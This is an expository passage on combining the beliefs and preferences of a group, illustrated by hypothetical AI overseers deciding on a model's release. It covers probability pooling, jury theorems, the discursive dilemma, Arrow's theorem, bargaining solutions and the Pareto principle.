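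When evidence is private, a formula should meet a different requirement. It should give the same probability whether a member includes its evidence in its report or shares it with the group after pooling. Geometric pooling fails this requirement. Suppose that A and B are both at 0.5, and A runs a further test whose positive result raises its probability to 0.8. If A reports 0.8, the pooled probability is 0.67, but if the group pools first and then learns the result, it reaches 0.8. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative formulas meet the requirement in general. They therefore recommend geometric pooling when members interpret the same evidence differently, as B and C do, and multiplicative pooling when each member has separate evidence.

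They think linear pooling can be justified only as a fair procedure, not as a way of using evidence well. Its main attraction is simplicity. If there are more than two possible states of the world, it is the only method that preserves unanimity and makes the group's probability for each event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. This prevents anyone from changing the group's opinion on one question by adding others to the agenda. But the weights must be the same for every event, so a group can't give a cybersecurity laboratory more weight on hacking and a biology laboratory more weight on pathogens. The resulting numbers might not be consistent with the laws of probability.

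*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) mentions an argument for linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. If a group uses any other method, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For instance, when A and B are both at 0.5, each expects 0.5 to be more accurate than 0.8, but each is judging only by its own evidence. If A learned that B's 0.5 came from a separate positive test, A would move to 0.8 and no longer prefer the average. The argument seems more persuasive for people who have already taken each other's evidence into account.

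### How well averages do

The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the members, wherever their evidence comes from. If two forecasters say 0.3 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265. The squared error of the mean forecast, 0.55, is about 0.20. A group that doesn't know how its members' evidence overlaps can therefore average safely, though it may give up a good deal of accuracy.

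Sometimes an average is exactly right. Tammet and colleagues imagine a question about "Cambridge" that is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a probability of 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, the right answer is the average, 0.55. Multiplying the two numbers would make no sense, because they are not separate pieces of evidence about one city.

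Tammet and colleagues used simulated bets at even odds to measure the cost of using the wrong formula. In each round, a bettor put a share of its money equal to the pooled probability on the event and the rest against it. When the reports rested on independent evidence and the prior was 1/2, a bettor who used the average had about 54% as much money after ten rounds as one who multiplied the odds, and about 1/478 as much after 100 rounds. In the simulation where a question had two possible readings, mistakenly multiplying the odds cost almost the same per round. So neither formula is the cautious choice in every setting.

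Checking only whether a forecast was on the right side of 1/2 can miss these differences. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two reports, the equal-weight average, the geometric average and simple multiplication without a prior correction always fall on the same side of 1/2. But an overseer's release threshold is unlikely to be exactly 1/2. If both reports are 0.2, both averages are 0.2 and simple multiplication gives 0.06, so an overseer with A's threshold of 0.1 would oppose release using either average but accept it using simple multiplication.

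Forecasting researchers often deal with partly independent evidence by averaging first and then pushing the result towards 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. They take the geometric average of the odds and raise it to a power a:

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

With a = 1 this is ordinary geometric pooling, and with a = n it is simple multiplication. If two forecasters both say 0.7, the pooled probability is 0.7 when a is 1, 0.78 when a is 1.5 and 0.84 when a is 2. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The blog post *Aggregating forecasts* describes research that fitted the power to data and found that the value that minimized squared error was between 1.161 and 3.921. The best amount of extremizing evidently varies a lot, and it should depend on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps and whether they are already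 overconfident. If two forecasters with independent evidence and a prior of 1/2 each report odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies only 4 to 1, a plain geometric average is exactly right.

Extremizing would not help A and B after their positive tests. They both report 0.5, which means odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The formula pushes opinions away from 0.5, but the evidence moved A and B away from their prior of 0.2, so they would need to push away from that instead. Their average odds are 4 times the prior odds of 1/4. Squaring that factor gives 16, and multiplying the prior odds by 16 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 0.8 again. A power of 1.5 would give 0.67, a compromise that might suit partly overlapping tests.

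### Majority votes on questions of fact

In many committees, members vote yes or no instead of giving probabilities, and the majority wins. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if the voters are independent, equally reliable and each better than chance, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

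0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With eleven voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. It is right 35% of the time with three voters and 25% with eleven.

Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem's near-certainty is too good to be true, and they blame the independence assumption. The theorem doesn't require every voter to be competent, because near-certainty still follows if voters are better than chance on average. But it does require independence, and voters read the same reports, learned the same theories and may even be sitting in the same overheated room. Any such common cause can lead many of them into the same error. The table compares independent voters with two groups that share a source of error. In the middle column, the available evidence is sound 90% of the time and misleading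 10% of the time. Each voter is right with probability 0.75 when the evidence is sound and 0.25 when it is misleading. In the last column, everyone copies one report that is right 70% of the time.

| Voters | Independent errors | Evidence sometimes misleading | All copy one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

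A single voter is right 70% of the time in every column, so checking individual track records would not reveal the problem. In the middle column, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy can't exceed 0.9. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend this more modest conclusion, that larger groups are more reliable but not infallible. If eleven overseers all relied on a developer's own evaluation, having one of them run a separate test would help more than adding a twelfth vote.

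A simple majority is also not always the right quota. Suppose three overseers run independent tests of the kind A and B used, starting from the same prior of 0.2, and each votes according to its own result. The probability of danger is 0.06 if one test is positive, 0.5 if two are, and 0.94 if all three are. A group with A's threshold of 0.1 should therefore block release if at least two members vote to block it, but a group with B's threshold of 0.6 should do so only if the vote is unanimous. List makes the same point about criminal trials in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. Trials often require more than a simple majority to convict because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. A group's aims can thus affect a vote about facts through the choice of quota. This assumes that members vote sincerely, but even voters who want only the right answer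 can have strategic reasons not to.

### Votes on connected questions

Overseers E, F and G must decide whether releasing an AI model is dangerous. They agree that release is dangerous if and only if the model has a certain harmful capability and its safeguards fail. They vote as follows.

| | The model has the capability | The safeguards fail | Release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | yes | yes | yes |
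| F | yes | no | no |
| G | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each overseer's are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma. The overseers will declare the release dangerous if they vote on the two premises and deduce the conclusion, but safe if they vote on the conclusion directly.

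One might hope that some cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that none can if it has to meet five conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions.
- It treats all members equally.
- It decides every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement.
- It always reaches a decision on each statement.
- Its decisions are consistent with each other.

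The proof for E, F and G is short. Because the rule treats members equally and uses only the votes on each statement, only the number of votes matters. When two members accept a statement and one rejects it, the rule must accept either the statement or its negation, and it must make the same choice whenever the votes split this way. If it always sides with the majority, the group accepts that the model has the capability, that the safeguards fail, and that release is not dangerous, which is a contradiction. If it always sides with the minority, the group accepts that the model lacks the capability, that the safeguards work, and that release is dangerous, which is also a contradiction.

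List calculated how often voting on two premises and voting on the conclusion would give different results. If each member is equally likely to hold any consistent set of opinions, the results differ in close to 25% of cases when the group is large. A majority accepts the capability about half the time and, independently, accepts that the safeguards fail about half the time, so both premises pass about a quarter of the time. A vote on the conclusion still fails, because only about a quarter of the members accept both premises. The same kind of calculation gives a rate of about 9% for Condorcet's voting paradox with three candidates. These are not estimates for real committees, whose members' opinions are rarely spread so evenly.

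A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the five conditions. Discussion may bring members' opinions close enough to avoid the problem, but this isn't guaranteed. A group could also require a large supermajority for every statement and leave any statement without one undecided, but E, F and G would then decide nothing. The more practical options are to vote only on the premises or only on the conclusion.

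A regulator that must give reasons for its decisions may prefer to vote on the premises, since its published reasons will then support what it does. But this method can reject a policy that everyone supports. In List's example, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific, one for religious and one for economic reasons. If they vote on the reasons, each reason loses by two to one, so the legislature rejects the policy.

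When the question is factual, it makes sense to compare procedures by how likely they are to find the truth. Suppose that eleven overseers are each right 70% of the time on each premise, independently, and that the release really is dangerous. A majority recognises each premise with probability 0.92, so voting on the premises gives the right conclusion with probability 0.92², or about 0.85. An individual overseer recognises both premises with probability only 0.49, so if the eleven vote on the conclusion instead, a majority votes "dangerous" only about 47% of the time. Because 0.49 is below one half, adding overseers would lower this figure further. If the model has the capability but its safeguards work, voting on the conclusion produces fewer false alarms, and is right with probability about 0.985, against 0.93 for voting on the premises.

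Voting on the overall conclusion can also work better than voting on the separate questions behind it. List imagines a space agency's board judging whether a shuttle has a dangerous fault. Its experts may be fairly good at sensing that something is wrong but poor at identifying the faulty part. Suppose one of three parts is faulty, and each of eleven experts suspects that part with probability 0.3 and each of the other two with probability 0.15. Each expert then detects a problem 60% of the time. If the board votes on whether the shuttle is safe, a majority detects the problem about 75% of the time. If it votes on each part separately, there is only about an 8% chance that a majority will blame the same part, so the board will usually declare the shuttle safe. A group should therefore vote on the questions that its members can judge better than chance. For overseers, this could mean voting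 on the capability and the safeguards when there are good tests for each, and on overall danger when the evidence is a general pattern of worrying behaviour.

Using probabilities avoids the inconsistency. As Dietrich and Spiekermann note, a group can average its members' probabilities for each statement separately, and the averages will be coherent if each member's probabilities are. Suppose E gives each premise a probability of 0.9, F gives 0.9 to the capability and 0.2 to failing safeguards, and G gives 0.2 to the capability and 0.9 to failing safeguards. If each member treats the premises as independent, their probabilities that release is dangerous are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.18, and the average is 0.39.

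A milder form of the dilemma remains. The average probability of each premise is 0.67, and 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.44, not 0.39. Every overseer thinks the premises are independent, but their averaged opinion implies that the premises are dependent. Dietrich and List have studied premise-based pooling, in which a group pools opinions on the premises and derives the rest from them. If the overseers did this and kept their shared view that the premises are independent, they would arrive at 0.44. Using 0.44 instead of 0.39 would not change what either A or B recommends, because both figures lie between their release thresholds.

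## How preferences are combined by voting and bargaining

After overseers A and B share one positive and one negative test result, both assign a probability of 0.2 to the AI model being dangerous. At that probability, releasing the model has an expected utility of −1 for A and 2 for B, while blocking it has a utility of 0 for both. They have no more evidence to share, so if they must act jointly, they need a rule for turning their conflicting preferences into one decision.

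With only two options, majority voting is the natural rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of vote in the right direction, breaking a tie if there was one. But A and B have one vote each, so they tie. They may also not want to treat both options alike. Under a rule that keeps the model blocked until every overseer agrees to release it, A gets its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of bias to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, and many people would think it right for a dangerous technology too, but adopting such a rule still means choosing between A's aims and B's in advance.

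### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a third overseer, H, joins the panel, and the panel adds a third option, which is to restrict the model to licensed customers whom the overseers supervise. A thinks this leaves some risk but is better than open release. B thinks the scheme would cost more to run than it is worth and would rather block the model. H likes the scheme and thinks blocking is the worst option.

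| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | block | restrict | release |
| B | release | block | restrict |
| H | restrict | release | block |

A and B prefer blocking to restricting, A and H prefer restricting to releasing, and B and H prefer releasing to blocking. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, as in Condorcet's paradox. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome.

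If all rankings of three options are equally likely, three overseers produce a cycle in 12 of 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time, compared with about 9% for a large group. Cycles become more likely with more options. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, points out that equal likelihood is the worst case. In a large electorate, a slight lean towards suitable rankings makes a cycle almost impossible, and several studies have found that real cycles are rare. This is less reassuring for a panel of three, because the result depends on having many voters.

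In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of combining rankings would do better. He proposed five conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings. This excludes rules that work only when the voters already think alike.
- **Ordering.** The rule ranks all the options without cycles. This excludes a series of majority votes on pairs of options.
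- **Weak Pareto principle.** If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too. This excludes a ranking fixed in advance by custom or law.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. This excludes most systems that award points.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No member's preferences prevail in every case.

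Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

A simplified version of Arrow's theorem, for three overseers, has a short proof. Suppose the rule treats all overseers alike and all options alike, which is more than Arrow required. Independence then means that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how many overseers prefer each. When the overseers split two to one, the rule can follow the majority, follow the minority or declare a tie, and it must do the same for every such split. Following the majority produces the cycle above, and following the minority reverses it.

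The remaining case is that a two-to-one split produces a tie. Suppose one overseer ranks the options block, restrict, release, another ranks them block, release, restrict, and the third ranks them restrict, block, release. The overseers split two to one on block against restrict and on restrict against release, so both pairs tie. Block must then tie with release, which violates the Pareto principle because all three overseers prefer block to release.

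In practice, most voting methods for three or more options violate independence. One is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Suppose four overseers vote. Two rank the options block, restrict, release, and two rank them restrict, block, release. Block and restrict get 6 points each, and block wins because ties go to the stricter option. If one of the overseers who favour restriction then moves release up to second place, block drops to 5 points and restrict wins with 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether blocking is better than restricting.

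AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. According to *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, a common training method called Direct Preference Optimization in effect ranks responses by a kind of Borda score, which is how often each response would win against the alternatives. This holds only under simplifying assumptions about which pairs people see and how they choose. For example, if the comparisons include unusually many long responses, a different response may rank first even though people's preferences haven't changed.

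### Strategic voting

The overseer that moved release up to second place may have come to prefer release to blocking, or it may have lied. If its true ranking was still restrict, block, release, it got its first choice instead of its second by lying.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this weakness is nearly universal. Their theorem concerns rules that pick a winner and need not rank the other options. If such a rule accepts all combinations of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, allows at least three options to win, and has no dictator, then in some situation a voter can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Redesigning the ballot therefore cannot remove the incentive to misreport.

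The theorem doesn't imply that voters will often lie successfully. They need to know roughly how the others will vote, and under some rules the best false ballot is hard to compute. These obstacles protect a large electorate better than a panel of three overseers who have already discussed their views. The theorem also doesn't apply when only two outcomes are possible. In a majority vote between blocking and releasing, neither A nor B could gain by voting for the option it likes less.

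### Options that lie on a line

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black found a way around both theorems that works when voters' rankings are single-peaked. This means the options can be placed along a line so that each voter likes options less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The panel's options might be ordered by strictness, from release through restrict to block. A's ranking fits this line because it puts block first, restrict second and release last. H's fits because its favourite is in the middle. B's does not fit, because it puts both ends above the middle.

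If B instead ranked the options release, restrict, block, the cycle would disappear. A and H would prefer restricting to releasing, and B and H would prefer restricting to blocking. Black proved that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, the favourite of the median voter beats every other option in a majority vote.

A median is also hard to manipulate. Suppose three overseers must agree how long to delay a release, and they prefer delays of 0, 3 and 12 months. The median is 3 months, and it stays at 3 if the strictest overseer claims to want 24. The average would rise from 5 months to 9, so averaging would give an overseer that wanted a longer delay a reason to exaggerate.

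Black's result gives up universal domain, and it is useful only if the real options can be placed along a line. If one overseer cares about which countries get the model and another cares about how long the delay lasts, they may not see the options as stricter and looser versions of one thing. The economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. The panel of A, B and H fails even this condition, since each option appears once in every position.

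### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how much each overseer cares. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that a group should add up its members' utilities. His theorem covers groups that agree on the probabilities, as A and B do at 0.2. (When members' beliefs differ too, it no longer applies as it stands.)

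In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem with three conditions. Each member ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility. The group also ranks them by expected utility. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too, and it strictly prefers that lottery if any member does. The group must then rank lotteries by the sum of its members' expected utilities, with each member's utilities on a suitable scale.

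If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, the group must rate them equally, so its rating can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Since the group also follows expected utility theory, it must value a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their two values. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, meets both conditions.

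A group that tried to maximise the expected utility of its worst-off member would break the rule about coin tosses. If one outcome gives member A a utility of 1 and member B a utility of 0, and another gives the reverse, the group would value each outcome at 0 but a coin toss between them at 0.5. The economist Peter Diamond thought in 1967 that this counted against Harsanyi's conditions, because a group might reasonably prefer a coin toss that gives both members a chance.

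For A and B, the plain sum in the mixed case is −1 + 2 = 1, which favours release. If all of B's utilities were divided by four, release would be worth 0.5 to B and the sum would be −0.5, so the group should block the model. B would make the same choices on either scale, so its behaviour cannot show which one is right.

The choice of scale amounts to a choice of threshold for the group. If w is the weight on B's original utilities, the group should release the model when the probability of danger is below

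(1 + 3w) / (10 + 5w)

The group's threshold is about 0.16 when w = 1/4 and about 0.27 when w = 1. As w goes from zero towards infinity, the threshold moves from A's 0.1 to B's 0.6. Harsanyi's theorem shows that a group meeting his conditions acts as if it had some such weight, but it doesn't determine what the weight should be. Greaves defends Harsanyi against other criticisms but accepts that the theorem leaves the weight open.

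One of those other criticisms, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between risks but have not been shown to measure how well their lives go. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so there was no established quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. The dispute matters less for overseers, because a regulator's utilities describe its policy towards risk and not its happiness.

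A group could try to fix the weights with a neutral convention, but different conventions give different answers. Suppose it sets each overseer's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. A's utilities range from −9 to 1 and B's from −2 to 3, so the group divides A's by 10 and B's by 5. Relative to blocking, release is then worth −0.1 to A and 0.4 to B, so the group releases. If the group instead counts a safe release as equally valuable to both, it divides B's original utilities by three and leaves A's unchanged. Release is then worth −1 to A and 0.67 to B, so the group blocks. Both conventions sound fair, and neither is based on any fact about A and B.

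Arrow thought "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Many economists have agreed, but Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that people make such comparisons sensibly all the time. He takes up a suggestion by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit. This might work for people's feelings, but it is hard to see how it would apply to two institutions. The legislature or treaty that created them could set the weights instead, by specifying how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit.

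Richer information about preferences also lets a group escape Arrow's theorem only if it allows some comparison between people. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough if each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale. A group that can compare gains and losses between people can add them up, and one that can compare how well off people are can favour the worst-off.

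### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory doesn't need a common scale, because it starts from what happens if the parties fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem by listing the utilities that each possible agreement would give the two parties, together with the utilities of their fallback. If an agreement gives them u₁ and u₂ and the fallback gives them d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution is the agreement, at least as good as the fallback for both, that maximises

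(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Suppose the costly licensing scheme has failed to win support, and A and B have designed two trials that both prefer to blocking. In the wide trial many companies may use the model, and in the narrow trial only a few may. If A and B can't agree on a trial, the fallback is blocking, which is worth 0 to both.

| Agreement | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum | Product | Sum, B's scale ÷ 4 | Product, B's scale ÷ 4 |
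|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide trial | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Narrow trial | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.10 |

The wide trial has the larger sum on B's original scale, but the narrow trial has the larger sum on the smaller one. The narrow trial has the larger product on every scale, because moving from the wide trial to the narrow one always multiplies A's gain by 5/3 and B's by 2/3, which multiplies the product by 10/9.

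Nash assumed that the parties can also agree on a lottery between options, and proved that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Independence of scale.** Shifting or stretching either party's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
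- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the chosen agreement and the fallback remain, the choice stays the same.

The last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's but is a different requirement. Nash's solution violates Arrow's version, extended to utilities, because its ranking of the two trials also depends on a third option, the fallback. This dependence lets it avoid the impossibility without comparing utilities.

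If A and B allow lotteries between the two trials, they can get a slightly higher product than by choosing the narrow trial outright. A three-in-four chance of the narrow trial and a one-in-four chance of the wide one is worth 0.45 to A and 0.9 to B, for a product of 0.405. Regulators would probably be embarrassed to draw lots, but they might find a trial of intermediate size that each values about as much as the lottery.

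Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that new opportunities for a party can leave it worse off under Nash's solution. Suppose the possible agreements are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) to A and B, lotteries over them are allowed, and both parties get 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). A new safeguard then makes (1, 0.7) possible. For any utility A might receive, the most B could get is now at least as high as before. Yet the solution moves to (1, 0.7), so B's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

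Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last condition with a requirement that such an expansion never harm the party it favours. Their solution is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same share of the most it could gain. In the example, B's utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.77. For the two trials, A could gain at most 0.5 and B at most 1.2. A lottery with a 55% chance of the narrow trial gives each party about 82% of its maximum, which is somewhat better for B than Nash's solution. Like Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's doesn't depend on the utility scales. Which solution is fairer seems to depend on whether a party's best possible outcome should count even if it was never likely.

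The fallback usually matters more than the choice between these formulas. Suppose B can approve a small pilot on its own, and the pilot is worth 0.6 to B and nothing to A. B's gain is then 0.6 from the wide trial and only 0.2 from the narrow one. The products of A's and B's gains are 0.18 for the wide trial and 0.10 for the narrow one, so Nash's solution switches to the wide trial. Or suppose the developer may release the model unless both overseers object. The fallback is then an unrestricted release, worth 2 to B and −1 to A. B values this more than either trial, so it refuses both, and A has to accept the release.

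A law that sets what happens when overseers disagree can therefore determine much of the outcome before they meet. Each overseer also has reason to improve its own fallback, or worsen the other's, instead of looking for a better agreement. Neither bargaining solution corrects for this, because both take the fallback as given.

### Whether preferences can be updated

Preferences between policies, like beliefs, can change in response to evidence, so a group may not have to settle disagreements about policy by voting or bargaining alone. For example, one more negative test would lead A to prefer releasing the model to blocking it. In List's example, a person switches from coal to nuclear power after learning how each affects the environment, but still prefers a clean environment to a polluted one.

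The standard models assume that preferences between fully described outcomes stay fixed. List describes several ways discussion might change these deeper preferences too. A person may notice that two of their aims conflict, or may start to care about a consideration they knew about but had ignored. For instance, an overseer might have judged a release only by its effects on users at home until a colleague asked about people abroad. The overseer already knew those people existed, so it hasn't learned a new fact, but it may come to rank the outcomes differently.

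Still, there is no counterpart of Bayes' rule for working out how far such a discussion should move A's loss of 9, or whether it should move it at all. List has also proved that a natural way of modelling such changes fails. In this model, each person's ranking of two options after a discussion depends only on how everyone ranked those two beforehand. The process must also accept any starting rankings, yield consistent ones, preserve unanimous agreement and not make anyone ignore their own earlier view altogether. With three or more options, the only process that meets these conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind. When a discussion does change minds, the new rankings must therefore depend on something more, such as people's reasons or their views on other options.

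There is some evidence that discussion gives preferences more structure without making people agree. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared rankings before and after discussion of thirteen issues in nine such polls. For each issue they found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded what share had single-peaked rankings along it. (For A, B and H the share would be two thirds, which is the lowest possible with three options and no ties.)

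| | Change in share with single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|
| All thirteen issues | +10.1 percentage points |
| Ten issues of low or moderate prominence | +13.4 |
| Three prominent issues | −0.6 |

The less prominent issues included how Texas should meet its electricity needs, and the prominent ones were the future of the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell slightly. So people often came to see a question in the same terms while still preferring different options.

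The share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew more about the issue at the end, compared with 5.2 points among the rest. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning and thinking, not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. But people who do well on a final quiz may simply have been more interested or better educated from the start. The standard errors are also rough, because the best-fitting line can change between the two questionnaires.

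The polls don't show that anyone's deeper preferences changed. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by about 22 points out of 100, so new beliefs alone could have changed their rankings of energy policies. The findings may also not apply well to AI overseers, which are institutions with fixed mandates and have often argued about an issue for years. In that respect they are more like the participants who discussed the monarchy, whose rankings became no more structured. At best, A and B might agree that they are arguing about how much risk to accept for a given benefit. That would help a vote produce a stable result, but A and B would still be at opposite ends of the line.

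### Whether an aim can be mistaken

Moral realists, such as G. E. Moore, hold that some outcomes are worse than others, whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, then when A and B disagree about how bad a dangerous release would be, they disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is wrong. Each should then treat the other's view as evidence, much as it would treat the other's test result, and the methods for combining beliefs would apply to values too.

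List describes a 2015 model of this kind by the economists Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins. Each person sincerely states a ranking that expresses their belief about which options are truly better for the group. People can persuade only those whose rankings are already close enough to their own. If people are reasonably open to persuasion, a carefully arranged series of conversations followed by a suitable vote leads the group to the true ranking, but this generally fails if they listen only to those who almost agree with them. The result depends heavily on two assumptions that aren't guaranteed in real moral arguments: at least one person starts with each possible ranking, and nobody who is right about a pair of options ever gives up that view.

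Even if moral realism is true, it might not help A and B much. They could work out how far to trust a safety test because they knew how often it flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones. Nobody has a comparable record for a regulator's moral judgments, because there is no agreed way to check whether they are correct. Some of the overseers' aims may not be moral judgments at all. If the law tells B to promote industry and A to protect the public, they can want different things without either making a mistake. The panel must also decide about the model long before philosophers settle whether moral realism is true.

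The realist can fairly answer that this doesn't justify ignoring the other side. If A thinks it might be wrong about values, B's disagreement gives it some reason to reconsider. But suppose A decides that its own utilities and B's are equally likely to be correct. In the mixed case, release then has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so A should accept it. If B's scale is divided by four, the expected value is −0.25, and A should oppose release. A therefore has to compare the two scales itself, and it has no better way to do so than the two overseers had.

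## Choosing for a group whose beliefs and aims both differ

When overseers A and B voted or bargained over a release, they agreed on the probability of danger and differed only in their aims. Suppose now that they differ in both. They have shared their evidence about a new AI model but started from different priors, so A gives a probability of 0.05 that it is dangerous and B gives 0.55. Each probability is below that overseer's release threshold, which is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so both want to release the model. It may seem obvious that an official deciding on their behalf should do what they both want.

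### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

A natural plan for such a group is to average the members' probabilities, average their utilities, and then take the action with the highest expected utility. The average probability of danger is 0.3. A safe release is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, an average of 2, and a dangerous one is worth −9 and −2, an average of −5.5. The group's expected utility from release is

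0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−5.5) = −0.25

Blocking is worth 0, so the group blocks a model that both of its members want to release. This violates the Pareto principle.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a more dramatic example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. For each man, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel is worth 0, and losing, which is fatal, is worth −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects

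0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

and prefers to fight. If the group averages their beliefs, each man has an even chance of winning. The average utility of the duel is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so the group expects −2 and would call it off.

Other methods have the same problem as a simple average. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that no reasonable method of combining beliefs and utilities into one probability and one utility function always respects the Pareto principle.

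The two overseers show why. Suppose each could win a prize that matters only to itself, such as a larger budget. The group first chooses between two tickets for A's prize. One wins if the model turns out to be dangerous, and the other has a 30% chance of winning, decided by a lottery machine that everyone trusts. A prefers the lottery ticket because it puts the probability of danger at only 0.05, and B doesn't care. If the group sides with A, as the strong form of the Pareto principle requires when nobody objects, its own probability of danger must be below 0.3. The group then chooses between the same two tickets for B's prize. B prefers the ticket on danger because it puts the probability at 0.55, and A doesn't care. To side with B, the group's probability must be above 0.3, so no single probability lets it side with A in the first choice and B in the second.

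A weaker form of the principle applies only when every member strictly prefers the same option. Mongin (2015) explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a group can satisfy this version, but only if its probabilities or its utilities are those of one member, which is a form of dictatorship.

To avoid dictatorship, a group must therefore give something up. It could stop using a single probability and judge A's prize by A's beliefs and B's prize by B's, or it could sometimes overrule its members when they agree. According to Mongin, most writers prefer the second option because they regard maximising expected utility as a basic requirement of rationality.

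### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin thinks the Pareto principle is unconvincing here even without the impossibility theorem. In one of his examples, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people hate the traditional way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others love their traditions and want the bridge because they expect it to make life more convenient and change very little else. Everyone is in favour of the bridge, but if they agreed on what it would do, one side would probably turn against it.

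Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement that exists only because differences in belief and in preference cancel out. He argues that someone who decides for a group must have reasons that come from the members' own. When the members' reasons conflict but happen to support the same option, that overlap gives no further reason to choose it. His argument doesn't show that the option is bad, and Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that the two men's agreement can't justify the duel.

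Mongin shows that in the standard model, whenever two people assign different probabilities to an event and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, one can construct options on which they agree for opposite reasons.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. A prize that depends on a fair coin toss qualifies, but the duel does not. They proved that a group meets this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. (The theorem by itself allows negative weights, and it also allows one member to have all the weight, but stronger versions of the condition can rule these out.)

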